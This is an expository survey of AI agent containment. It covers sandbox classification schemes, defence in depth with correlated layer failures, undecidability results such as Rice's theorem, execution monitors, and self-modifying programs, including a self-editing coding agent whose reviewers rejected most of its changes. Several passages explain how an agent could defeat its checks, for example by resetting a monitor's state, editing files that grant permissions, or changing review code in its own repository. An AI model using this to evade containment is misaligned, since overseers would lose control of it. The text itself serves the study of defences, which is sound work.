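| SL5 weight enclave | Rate at which data leaves | Staff and the hardware that limits output | Slow transfers and restricted access | No |

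Every limit in the table that an agent could rewrite is either a permission check in the agent's own runtime or a limit on what the agent has reason to do.

One product can have both durable and fragile limits. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms around Claude Cowork's virtual machine are outside the guest kernel and would survive even if the agent took full control inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel enforces the other four.

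### One coding agent under every scheme

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can edit its tools, memory, prompts and core program. Several AI models review each proposed change to the program before it takes effect. A separate supervisor handles the operator's stop command before the agent sees it, and the agent can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. One copy, called Hope, ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to its own code. Its reviewers blocked 63.5% of its recent attempts.

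*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a coding agent's edit as a change to the agent only if it persistently alters how the agent handles later tasks. By this definition, an agent changes itself when it fixes its own search tool but not when it fixes a customer's website.

If an operator runs such an agent in a microVM, the microVM is a box under Bostrom's scheme, and the spending limit is perhaps a mild form of stunting. The stop command isn't a tripwire, because a person has to issue it. The review doesn't clearly fit any of his categories, since it limits what the agent can become rather than what it can do now.

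Babcock and colleagues would probably classify the microVM and stop command as light containment. A review that rejects most changes is at least medium. They would want more than light containment here because the agent improves itself.

Prasakis would put the agent in the separate-kernel class and keep it there no matter how often it rewrote its tools. Jing and colleagues would look for the first failure and assign it to a boundary. A bad tool belongs to the tool boundary, and text that a user plants in the agent's memory belongs to the user boundary. If several agents share that memory, the problem can belong to the boundary between agents.

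In Singh and colleagues' scheme, this is an agent-based sandbox, and its evidence consists of tool-call logs and records of the environment. Each accepted edit to the agent makes that evidence a little less relevant, because the logs and records describe an earlier version.

The design partly sacrifices each of the properties in Gumbau Mezquita's classification. Protected files limit which changes the agent can make, waiting for reviewers takes time, and the reviewers are AI models that can be wrong.

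Classification schemes differ most sharply on whether it matters that an agent modifies itself. Self-modification changes nothing in a scheme that classifies designs by the barrier around the agent, but in one that classifies them by a guarantee about the agent inside, each modification raises the question of whether the guarantee still holds.

Neither view is enough if the agent can edit files that control its containment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that skills, settings and similar extensions are files that can name programs or allow tools. These files may be in the same folder as harmless notes. An operator who lets an agent edit its notes should therefore check that none of those files also grants permissions.

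### Defence in depth

Babcock and colleagues expected every containment mechanism to have flaws, so they recommended defence in depth. An agent should be able to reach an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones, and alarms should let the developers shut it down before it gets further. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the approach to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against infection.

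If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts (100 × 100). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) extends this calculation to one in 10 billion, which would require five such layers.

If both layers are rules in the same kernel, and every failure comes from a flaw in that kernel, one flaw defeats both. They fail together once in 100, so the second layer adds no protection.

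Most pairs of layers are probably somewhere in between. Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor for the share of failures that have a common cause. If it is 10%, the calculation is:

- The common cause defeats both layers with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Separate causes defeat both with probability (0.9 × 0.01)<sup>2</sup> = 0.000081.
- Together, this is about 0.00108, or once in 925 attempts.

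If only a tenth of the failures share a common cause, a joint failure is nearly eleven times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would reduce the chance of a joint failure only to about 1 in 1,000, so the operator would do better to remove the common cause.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. Failures were correlated in all 15 pairs of defences the researchers could measure, with values from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together. More attacks got past the whole stack than multiplying the defences' individual failure rates would predict. Nearly all of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests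 that some attacks were hard for every defence to stop. Knowing this doesn't help an operator much, since a determined attacker will prefer those attacks. These defences filtered text, so the result is only indirect evidence about kernels and virtual machines.

Similar AI models make poor independent layers of containment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if models from one source write a program, defend it and test it, all three can miss the same flaw. It also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that Ouroboros's reviewers may share blind spots with the agent they review.

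Babcock and colleagues wanted the layers to be dissimilar so that they would not share flaws. The SL5 draft applies this idea by requiring encryption devices from different suppliers. But a new layer can itself be weak. Anthropic found that established virtual machine software and system-call filters held up well across its products, and that the flaws were in its own custom components.

Multiplying the failure rates of containment layers gives the overall failure rate only if each layer could stop the same action. A network filter and a file restriction may guard against different harms. If either failure is enough to cause damage, and each happens independently once in 100 attempts, damage occurs about once in 50 attempts.

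Repeated attempts also make a failure more likely. A pair of layers that fails on average once in 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts. The alarms matter because they can stop the attempts early.

A self-modifying agent's own code can be the common cause of failure. If the agent can edit its runtime, a single edit may remove two checks there, even if they are very different. Ouroboros keeps its review logic in the repository that the agent edits, and in the most permissive of its three modes the agent can change even protected files if the reviewers approve. The stop command and the spending limit are outside that repository, so an edit that weakened the review would leave them in place.

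## Impossibility results for fixed programs, and what they leave open

The weaknesses described so far belong to particular designs, such as a kernel that the agent shares with its host, a wrong setting, or two layers with the same flaw. An operator can hope to fix each one. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The mathematics is correct, but how much it means for containment depends almost entirely on the paper's definitions.

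### The Harm and Control functions

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. R must be able to act as a universal Turing machine, so it can run any other program. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

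They split this task between two functions:

- Harm(R, D) answers yes if running R on D would harm humans, and no if it wouldn't.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no.

The proof starts from the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that someone has already written reliable control strategies in a precise programming language, so it doesn't depend on the difficulty of defining harm. Control makes one decision about the whole run before the first step, so it can't let a program start and intervene later.

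To show that no Harm function can always be right, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, and does this:

1. It runs T on I.
2. If T stops, it runs HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step harms nobody, because T only computes and has no connection to the world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I, and otherwise runs forever without harming anyone. T might, for example, search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. To predict whether that run is harmful, Harm would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

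Now suppose Harm always returned the correct answer. We could then find out whether T stops on I by calling Harm on HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. Harm would return yes if T stops and no if it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such Harm function exists. No such Control function exists either, since we could infer Harm's answer from whether Control blocked the run.

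### Rice's theorem

This proof doesn't depend on harm. If HaltHarm printed the letter X at the end instead of hurting people, the same steps would show that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will print an X. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, known as Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property correctly for every program. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program computes and not on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

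The proof, as Gumbau Mezquita sets it out, follows the HaltHarm construction but replaces harm with an arbitrary property. Suppose a program that never produces any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, swap the roles.) Choose some program *q* that has it. Then, for any T and I, write a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result, and does whatever *q* would do. If T stops, the new program behaves exactly like *q*, so it has the property. If T doesn't stop, the new program never produces any output, so it lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

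A better definition of harm would not avoid the impossibility result, because Rice's theorem covers any definition in terms of the program's behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply the theorem to superintelligence, and conclude that people may not be able to tell when it has arrived.

But they state the theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Whether a machine has at most 100 states is a non-trivial property, and one can settle it by counting. One can also check whether a WebAssembly program's list of imported functions includes one that opens files by reading the program's text. Even some questions about behaviour are decidable if they cover only a limited number of steps. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of whether a program stops within 100 steps. In that time it can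 read at most 100 symbols of input, so a checker can try every possible input of that length.

### One program or all programs

Many press summaries presented the paper as proof that nobody can build complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the argument to Rice and objects that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

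The objection is right but needs qualifying, because the proof varies the input and not the program. HaltHarm is one short program, and no algorithm can sort its inputs into harmful and harmless ones. Studying a single agent doesn't remove the difficulty if that agent will run any program it comes across, since the unpredictability comes from the input. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal machine.

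CSER answered that an AI doesn't have to execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons. This reply was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, when coding agents routinely write and run programs in languages that can express any computation.

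Even for such an agent, an operator can ask whether HaltHarm could ever harm anyone, which is easier to answer than which of its runs are harmful. It could, since T might stop at once. The operator can see this from two lines of code and refuse to run HaltHarm at all.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, but he thinks such easier cases are beside the point. He argues that the worst case is what matters in security work, and that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". The stakes may well be that high, but the most dangerous program need not be the least predictable. A program that launches a missile as soon as it starts is extremely dangerous and easy to predict.

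CSER doesn't claim that AI will be predictable in practice. Complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresaw, and in its reply CSER calls this a great potential source of risk. Rice's theorem gives little extra reason to worry about it, because most programs that surprise their authors do so for reasons unrelated to halting.

### Blocking harmless runs

A container that refuses to run HaltHarm would not count as a container under the 2021 definition, because it also blocks the harmless runs. (In those runs T goes on forever and nothing ever comes out, so it is hard to see who would miss them.)

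A sound checker never approves an unsafe case, and a complete checker never rejects a safe one. The proof rules out a checker that is sound, complete and certain to finish, but an operator who gives up completeness can have the other two. The crudest way is to reject everything. Hamlen and colleagues describe a more useful way, which they call a conservative approximation. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but a checker can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. Such a checker never accepts a program that runs forever, though it also rejects one that stops after 101 steps.

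Nearly all real containment blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones. An air gap, for example, blocks every network message. Under the 2021 definition, locking a computer in a room without a network cable does not count as containment, because it also blocks harmless messages.

Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this trade-off, noting that putting an AI in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, might mean giving up the AI's benefits. Their theorem is best read as a precise version of that remark. It shows that, for programs this general, no container can block all harm without sometimes blocking harmless behaviour too. This is true, but unsurprising to anyone who already expected containment to have drawbacks.

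They add that people make progress on other unsolvable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. At best, they write, this leaves an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The proof allows all of these errors to be false alarms, so a cautious checker need not let any harmful runs through. The same distinction between false alarms and missed harmful runs applies to *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey of dozens of such theorems by Brcic and Yampolskiy. They conclude that theorems of this kind deny 100% guarantees of security, but the theorems only deny guarantees that come with no false alarms. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some of the results rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

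Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard prediction can be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves more symbols on it before stopping than any other machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. The best five-state machine known, from 1989, leaves 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper came out, there were about 40 other five-state machines that nobody had been able to prove would run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that if such small machines are this hard to analyze, inspecting a superintelligence must be harder.

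In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the 1989 machine was the champion. So an undecidable problem can still have solvable cases, but this one took 35 years even though the machines have only five states. That difficulty is a good reason not to build a container whose safety depends on predicting an arbitrary agent. It is less of a worry when verifying the container itself, which is a fixed program that engineers can keep small, as they did with the seL4 kernel.

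### The harmful operation

The proof also assumes that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. For an agent, this means somebody has connected a harmful tool. Containment largely consists of disconnecting such tools. If none of the available operations can do harm, then no program can, so the property is trivial and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof that containment is impossible relies on a program being contained. Its first step runs a program T, which can be any program, including a superintelligent one. That step is harmless only because a Turing machine, as they write, "is isolated from the external world".

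The assumption isn't unreasonable, however, because a useful agent usually keeps some ability to do harm. An oracle's answer can mislead its reader, and a coding agent can write a program that causes damage when run a month later. But the difficulty in these cases is recognizing the harm. Once the oracle has finished its answer, there is no question of whether it will stop, yet a reviewer may still miss the harm in the text because they don't know enough about medicine or about the person who will read it. No theorem about Turing machines explains that failure, and a computer that could solve the halting problem wouldn't fix it.

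### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary AI systems and look for a class of systems that it doesn't cover. They assume a judge function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They call an AI aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

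A neural network calculates its output with a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. A checker could run the network on each of them and apply the judge to every result, so the question is decidable. But an input of only 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2<sup>8000</sup> possibilities, a number with 2,409 digits. Melo and colleagues call this search intractable. They mention a faster method that divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple way, but prefer to avoid the search altogether.

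Their alternative is a filter. The system runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge is known to accept. The combined system's output therefore always passes the judge's check, whatever the network does. The filter doesn't need to predict the network's behavior, so it works equally well on a network that nobody understands. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

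Such questions can remain undecidable even for programs that always stop. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs T for *n* steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. This program finishes for every *n*, but it does harm for some *n* if and only if T eventually stops. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether such programs are safe for all inputs. The neural network can be checked because its inputs are also limited in length. A single time limit for all inputs would ensure that a program stops and would also limit how much input it can read, because reading takes time.

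Agents complicate matters because they run in loops. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its reply, so the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed length. An agent then calls the model repeatedly, and nothing guarantees that this outer loop will end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent an objective of the form

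U = R(s) − C(t)

where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a cost that grows with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much the better idea. The penalty works only if the agent pursues the objective it was given, while the counter stops an agent that doesn't. In either case the judge has to examine every action and not only the final answer, or it will miss harm done along the way.

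Stopping makes it possible in principle to determine whether a system is aligned, but, as Melo and colleagues stress, it doesn't make the system aligned. They also discuss the objection that every real computer has a finite memory and can therefore be checked in theory, but checking one exhaustively takes a much larger computer. A memory of a million bits has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. They would like designs that keep the number nearer 2<sup>80</sup>, which is still about a trillion trillion.

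### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite machines don't escape the problem. He uses a theorem about first-order logic, a language for statements about objects and the relations between them. The Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements in this language that hold in every finite collection of objects.

This proof also relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement that describes a completed run. Its objects are moments in time and squares of the tape, and its relations give the tape's contents, the head's position, and the machine's state at each moment. The statement requires the run to start correctly, follow the machine's rules at each step, and stop. A completed run involves only finitely many moments and squares, so the statement is true of some finite collection of objects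 exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could tell which statements are true of some finite collection would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations. He grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed configuration, but argues that the search may be hopeless. For the worst specifications in a very expressive logical language, checking even a fixed system is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for such problems. He gives the example of chess, which has around 10<sup>44</sup> positions. Every position has a correct evaluation, but no computer could go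 through them all.

Neither result applies to one particular, known machine. Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns all finite configurations at once, while an operator has one, or perhaps a data center full of similar ones. The hardness result concerns the worst specifications, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, and operators can choose theirs. In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one. The proof takes one sentence, because a diagonal move never changes the colour, and nobody has to look at 10<sup>44</sup> positions. Engineers do much the same when they design a container around a property that is easy to prove.

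The two papers hardly disagree about exhaustive checking, since both describe it as impractical for any sizeable system. Neither result affects the filter, because the filter examines one output at a time. Gumbau Mezquita's stronger argument is that a self-modifying system may change into a configuration that nobody has certified. This argument concerns whether safety persists, rather than finite machines as such.

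### Blocking without predicting

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Turing's undecidability result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if this is right, a firewall doesn't need to predict whether a program will ever contact a forbidden address, because it drops the connection when the program tries.

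Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies this approach can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and the permission checks in a kernel are both examples. A monitor knows what the program has done so far, but has no information about what it will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. A policy that a monitor can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

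- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put things right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. The term predates AI safety and means only that some "bad thing" never happens.

Rules about file access are safety properties, because breaking one means performing a forbidden operation, but exact rules about information flow are not. Lampson's confined service, for instance, might send its owner a bill for $12. Whether the amount leaks the customer's data depends on what the bill would have been with different data, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as Lampson's published price list, which prevents the leak but also blocks some bills that leak nothing.

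A monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody may be shut out of a resource forever, because however long someone has waited, they might still get their turn. A limit on the wait in seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce that either, because it can't stop the clock. It can enforce a limit measured in the program's steps, because it can stop the program.

One of Schneider's examples suits AI agents well. If an agent could leak private files, an operator can let it read files and send messages, rather than withholding either ability, and have a monitor forbid any message after a file read. The monitor has two states, so it needs only one bit of memory, and it doesn't require any information about the agent's intent. The agent may do anything until it reads a file. After that, the monitor stops it if it tries to send a message.

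The difficulty is deciding what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all. This is Lampson's problem of listing every channel. The monitor's guarantee covers only the operations on the list.

### Static checks, monitors and program rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitors with two other ways to enforce a policy. One is a static check, which accepts or rejects a program in finite time before it runs, so it can enforce exactly the decidable properties. The Control function of 2021 is a static check, and the proof shows that the property it would have to check is undecidable.

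A monitor can also enforce some policies whose violation is undecidable. Take the policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Replacing HarmHumans in HaltHarm with a write to the boot sector shows that whether an arbitrary program will ever violate this policy is undecidable. But a monitor only has to check the address of each write. It can let HaltHarm run for as long as T takes, and if T stops and the program tries to write to the boot sector, the monitor blocks it. This works without anyone knowing in advance whether T will stop. Being unable to predict a violation therefore doesn't imply being unable to prevent it, even for a property exactly as undecidable as the one in the 2021 proof.

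The third method is to rewrite the program before running it. The new program must always obey the policy, and if the original already did, the two must behave equivalently. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that keeps a file's existence secret. A program obeys this policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare two runs. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives leaves the file out. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. This works without determining which kind of program the original was. Sandboxes that show an agent only one working folder use the same method.

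| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program stops on at least one input | No | No | No |

"Yes" means that the method can enforce the policy exactly on every program. The policy in the last row requires something good to happen. A rewriter could replace every program with one that stops, but this would change the behavior of some programs that already obeyed the policy.

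Static checks are still useful because they don't slow the program down and they find problems before it runs, whereas a monitor may stop a job halfway and leave someone to clean up. They can also cover more programs if each one comes with a proof that it obeys the policy. There may be no general algorithm for finding such proofs, but checking one takes a finite time. The checker rejects programs without a valid proof, including some safe ones.

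### When a monitor is too late

Monitors have limits that the three conditions don't capture. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. To prevent two programs from using the resource at once, a monitor must accept an announcement only if the program will never use the resource again. Predicting this is as hard as the halting problem. If the monitor instead waits until the program uses the resource again, it can detect the violation but not prevent it.

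Giving an AI agent a password creates the same situation. The operator then has to predict how the agent will use it, unless every use still passes through something the operator controls. This is a strong argument for keeping passwords outside the agent's sandbox, as several of the earlier designs do.

A monitor can also hold back all of a program's actions until the program ends, then release all or none of them. If every run ends, this enforces any policy that an algorithm can check on a finished run. A coding agent whose changes wait for the user's approval works roughly like this. This method wouldn't suit the agent with the weather spreadsheet, because that agent has to send its request before it can receive the forecast.

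Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that can't calculate the right decision from one that can't observe the events the decision depends on. The second failure is probably more serious for AI. A monitor can observe file operations, connections and messages, but a kernel doesn't report "harm to humans" as an event. Someone has to translate harm into events that the kernel does report, and the guarantee is limited by the accuracy of that translation.

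### A monitor that the program cannot alter

Schneider's results assume conditions that any real monitor has to meet. The monitor needs enough memory for its records, which is rarely a problem, and enough control over the program to stop it. It also needs integrity, which means that it must receive a correct and complete account of what the program does, and that the program must not be able to change the monitor's records or rules.

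The monitor that forbids sending messages after a file has been read works only if the program cannot change the monitor's state. That state is a single bit, which records whether a file has been read. A program that can reset the bit can read every file on the disk and send them all without the monitor detecting a violation.

A kernel meets the condition because the processor protects it from the programs it checks. Rewriting a program can put the monitor inside it instead. Schneider describes prototypes for Intel processors and for Java that insert the checks into the program, along with variables that only the inserted code can reach. This avoids some of the overhead of a separate monitor, but it works only while the program can't edit the code that contains its monitor.

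## How results for fixed programs carry over to self-modifying ones

Most of the results so far assume a program whose text stays the same while it runs. The impossibility theorems don't depend on that assumption, so they also apply to self-modifying agents. The results that fail are mostly reassuring ones, because their proofs cover only one particular program or a limited kind of program, and self-modification can turn such a program into one the proof doesn't cover.

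### Why self-modification adds no computing power

Programs that change their own instructions are as old as electronic computers. A 1946 design included an instruction that could write a number into another instruction. A program could use this to call a subroutine, by first writing the return address into the subroutine's last instruction.

Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, took it as obvious that no form of self-modification lets a computer calculate anything new. To see why, suppose a program P rewrites itself as it runs. Someone can write a second program, an interpreter, that stores P's instructions as data and repeats these steps:

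1. Read P's next instruction.
2. Carry it out. If it tells P to overwrite another instruction, overwrite that instruction in the stored data.
3. Find out which instruction comes next, and start again.

The interpreter produces the same output as P, but its own code never changes. Turing's universal machine works in the same way.

Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey (2009), in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, studied malware that hides its real code by changing it. They defined exactly what each step of a self-modifying program does and showed that such programs can be rewritten as programs that never modify themselves. Their proof is constructive, which means it provides a method for the rewriting.

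The impossibility theorems carry over because an ordinary program is a self-modifying program that never modifies itself. A checker that could tell whether any self-modifying program will stop could therefore do the same for any ordinary program, which is impossible. Rice's theorem carries over in the same way, as does Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about harm, with the same limitations. Self-modification doesn't make these questions any harder in principle, since anyone with a method for fixed programs could rewrite a self-modifying program as a fixed one and apply the method to that.

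Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, extended Rice's theorem to some properties of how a program works, such as how fast its running time grows with the size of its input. They also proved that if a checker always reaches a verdict and rejects every program that computes a given forbidden function, then for every other function it must reject at least one program that computes it. For example, the checker will reject some version of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous". An agent that tidied its code without changing what the code does could therefore lose its approval.

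The equivalence between self-modifying and fixed programs covers only what they compute. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* points out that the theory leaves out the timing of outside inputs, programs running at the same time, and the processor's internal state. An interpreter is usually slower than the program it runs and leaves different traces in the caches. Two programs with identical outputs can therefore differ in their covert channels.

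### A proof about text that changes

An example in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) shows how a correct analysis of a program's text can give the wrong answer about what the program does. The example program uses a stack, a pile of stored values that it can add to or remove from only at the top.

| Address | Instruction at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | Put 3 on the stack |
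| 2 | Put 11 on the stack |
| 4 | Change one byte at address 2 |
| 7 | Put the contents of a register on the stack |
| 9 | Jump to address 2 |
| 11 | Subtract 1 from a register |

If its text were fixed, this program would loop through addresses 2, 4, 7 and 9 forever and never reach address 11. But the program changes the byte that specifies the type of instruction, turning "put 11 on the stack" into "jump to 11". When it returns to address 2, it jumps to address 11, where it executes its seventh instruction. If address 11 held a forbidden operation, a checker that assumed fixed text would have approved the program.

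This is consistent with the equivalence result. A fixed program with the same behaviour exists, but its text is different, and the checker would need to examine that text.

A proof can cover a changing program if it takes the changes into account. *Certified self-modifying code* (2007) deals with programs that load, generate or alter code as they run. According to Touili and Ye, its method treats the code as ordinary data, so a proof can include statements about what the code will contain at each point. However, a person has to supply the invariants, which are statements that stay true throughout the run. For the program above, "address 2 always holds a stack instruction" is not an invariant, and an attempt to prove it would fail at address 4.

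### Reiter's fixed-size and growing programs

Reiter asked whether self-modification makes programs that start out very simple harder to analyse. He used Ianov schemata, which are flowcharts that give the order of operations and tests but don't specify what the operations do or how the tests turn out. Several questions about these schemata, including whether one halts and whether two are equivalent, are decidable because they concern only the routes through a finite chart.

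Reiter then added instructions that replace the operation in another box of the flowchart, or change where an arrow leads. Suppose box 1 does operation A, and some other box can change it to operation C. We can remove the modification by drawing the flowchart twice, once with A in box 1 and once with C. Wherever the original program would have changed box 1, the new one moves from the first drawing to the second. Reiter proved that a procedure like this always works for his programs. The result is an ordinary flowchart that performs the same operations and tests in the same order, so questions that are decidable for ordinary flowcharts are also decidable for his self-modifying ones.

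The program can also erase instructions, copy one over another, or create new ones if its original text spells them out. All of these amount to setting switches, and a program with finitely many switches has finitely many versions.

The method stops working when a program can grow without limit. In Reiter's example, a program starts with one copy of operation A and repeats a test. Each time the answer is yes, it adds another copy of A to itself. When the answer is no, it runs all the copies and stops, so the answers yes, yes and no make it do A three times. The program keeps count of the yeses through its own length. A fixed flowchart can't do this for every possible number of yeses, because it has nowhere to keep a count that can grow without limit.

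Reiter proved that growing programs can leave the class of Ianov schemata, so the methods for that class no longer apply to them. He did not prove that questions about these programs are undecidable.

Other simple kinds of program gain power from self-modification. Elgot and Robinson (1964), in *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages*, proved that programs built from restricted instructions can do more if they may change the addresses in those instructions. Rubinstein and Shutt (1993), in *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, let a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, change itself during a run. Even a weak form of their machine could recognise an important class of patterns that need a stack. These gains are possible because the original machines are too weak to run an interpreter. In a language that can express any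 computation, a fixed program can already do anything a self-modifying one can.

### Counting configurations

The difficulty that self-modification adds to checking a program depends largely on how much the program can rewrite. A small controller with 10 bits of memory, a fixed table of rules and no outside input has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible configurations. If it hasn't stopped after 1,024 steps, it must have repeated a configuration, and because the rules are fixed it will repeat the same loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable, and a computer that checks a million configurations a second can decide this in about a millisecond.

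If the controller can also rewrite its rules, which take up 20 bits, a configuration has to include the current rules, so there are 2<sup>30</sup> possible configurations, or about 1.07 billion. The same argument works, but checking them all takes about 18 minutes. With 60 bits of rules, the question would still be decidable, but checking would take about 37 million years.

The count drops if the controller can't reach most of these configurations. For example, if it can only switch between four rule tables that an engineer wrote in advance, it has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 configurations.

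Exhaustive checking does not work in general for programs with unlimited storage, because such a program may run forever without repeating a configuration. This is true whether the storage holds code or data. But some of these programs can still be analysed by other means.

### Self-modifying pushdown systems

A pushdown system has a finite list of rules and a stack that can grow without limit. Security researchers use it to model ordinary programs, which keep track of unfinished subroutines on a stack. Touili and Ye added modifying rules, each of which replaces one rule in the current list with another. They call each possible list a phase.

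The system can have only finitely many phases, because all the rules it could ever use are known at the start. Touili and Ye prove that every such system is equivalent to an ordinary pushdown system that records the current phase as part of its position in the program. Their proof resembles Reiter's extra drawings of the flowchart. One of their examples has four positions and four rules. Each rule is either in the current list or not, so there are up to 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 phases, and the equivalent ordinary system could need 64 positions. With 30 rules, it could need over a billion positions for each original one.

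They therefore developed algorithms that work directly on the self-modifying system and determine which configurations it can reach. The stack can be any height, so there may be infinitely many reachable configurations. The algorithms describe this set with a finite automaton that accepts exactly the stacks in it. In their experiments, this was much more efficient than translating the system first, and their tool successfully analysed several pieces of self-modifying malware.

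The method can handle an unlimited stack because the program can use only the top of it and the set of possible rules is finite. In practice, the method also relies on another program to work out what the registers and memory contain at each point, and it assumes that each change replaces one instruction with another that has the same number of operands (the values an instruction works on). Malware that alters a few bytes may fit these assumptions, but a coding agent that writes itself a new tool doesn't, since nobody can list every tool it might write.

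Self-modification can also make a decidable question undecidable. A Petri net is a model in which tokens sit in places, and each move takes a set number of tokens from some places and adds a set number to others. Whether an ordinary net can reach a given arrangement of tokens is decidable. In a self-modifying net, the numbers can depend on how many tokens a place holds. *Decidability and Complexity of Petri Net Problems* describes a move that requires twice as many tokens as the place contains. If the place holds three tokens, the move needs six, so it can happen only when the place is empty. The move therefore tests whether the place is empty, which an ordinary net can't do. With two such tests, a net can simulate any program, and all the main questions about it become undecidable.

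Restricting the changes makes some of these questions decidable again. If the number of tokens a move takes is fixed and only the number it adds can vary, an algorithm can decide whether the net must eventually stop. Whether the net can reach a given arrangement of tokens is still undecidable.

### Permissions that can change

An agent can also become more dangerous by gaining permissions, without any change to its code. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an operator can tell in advance who or what might eventually gain a permission.

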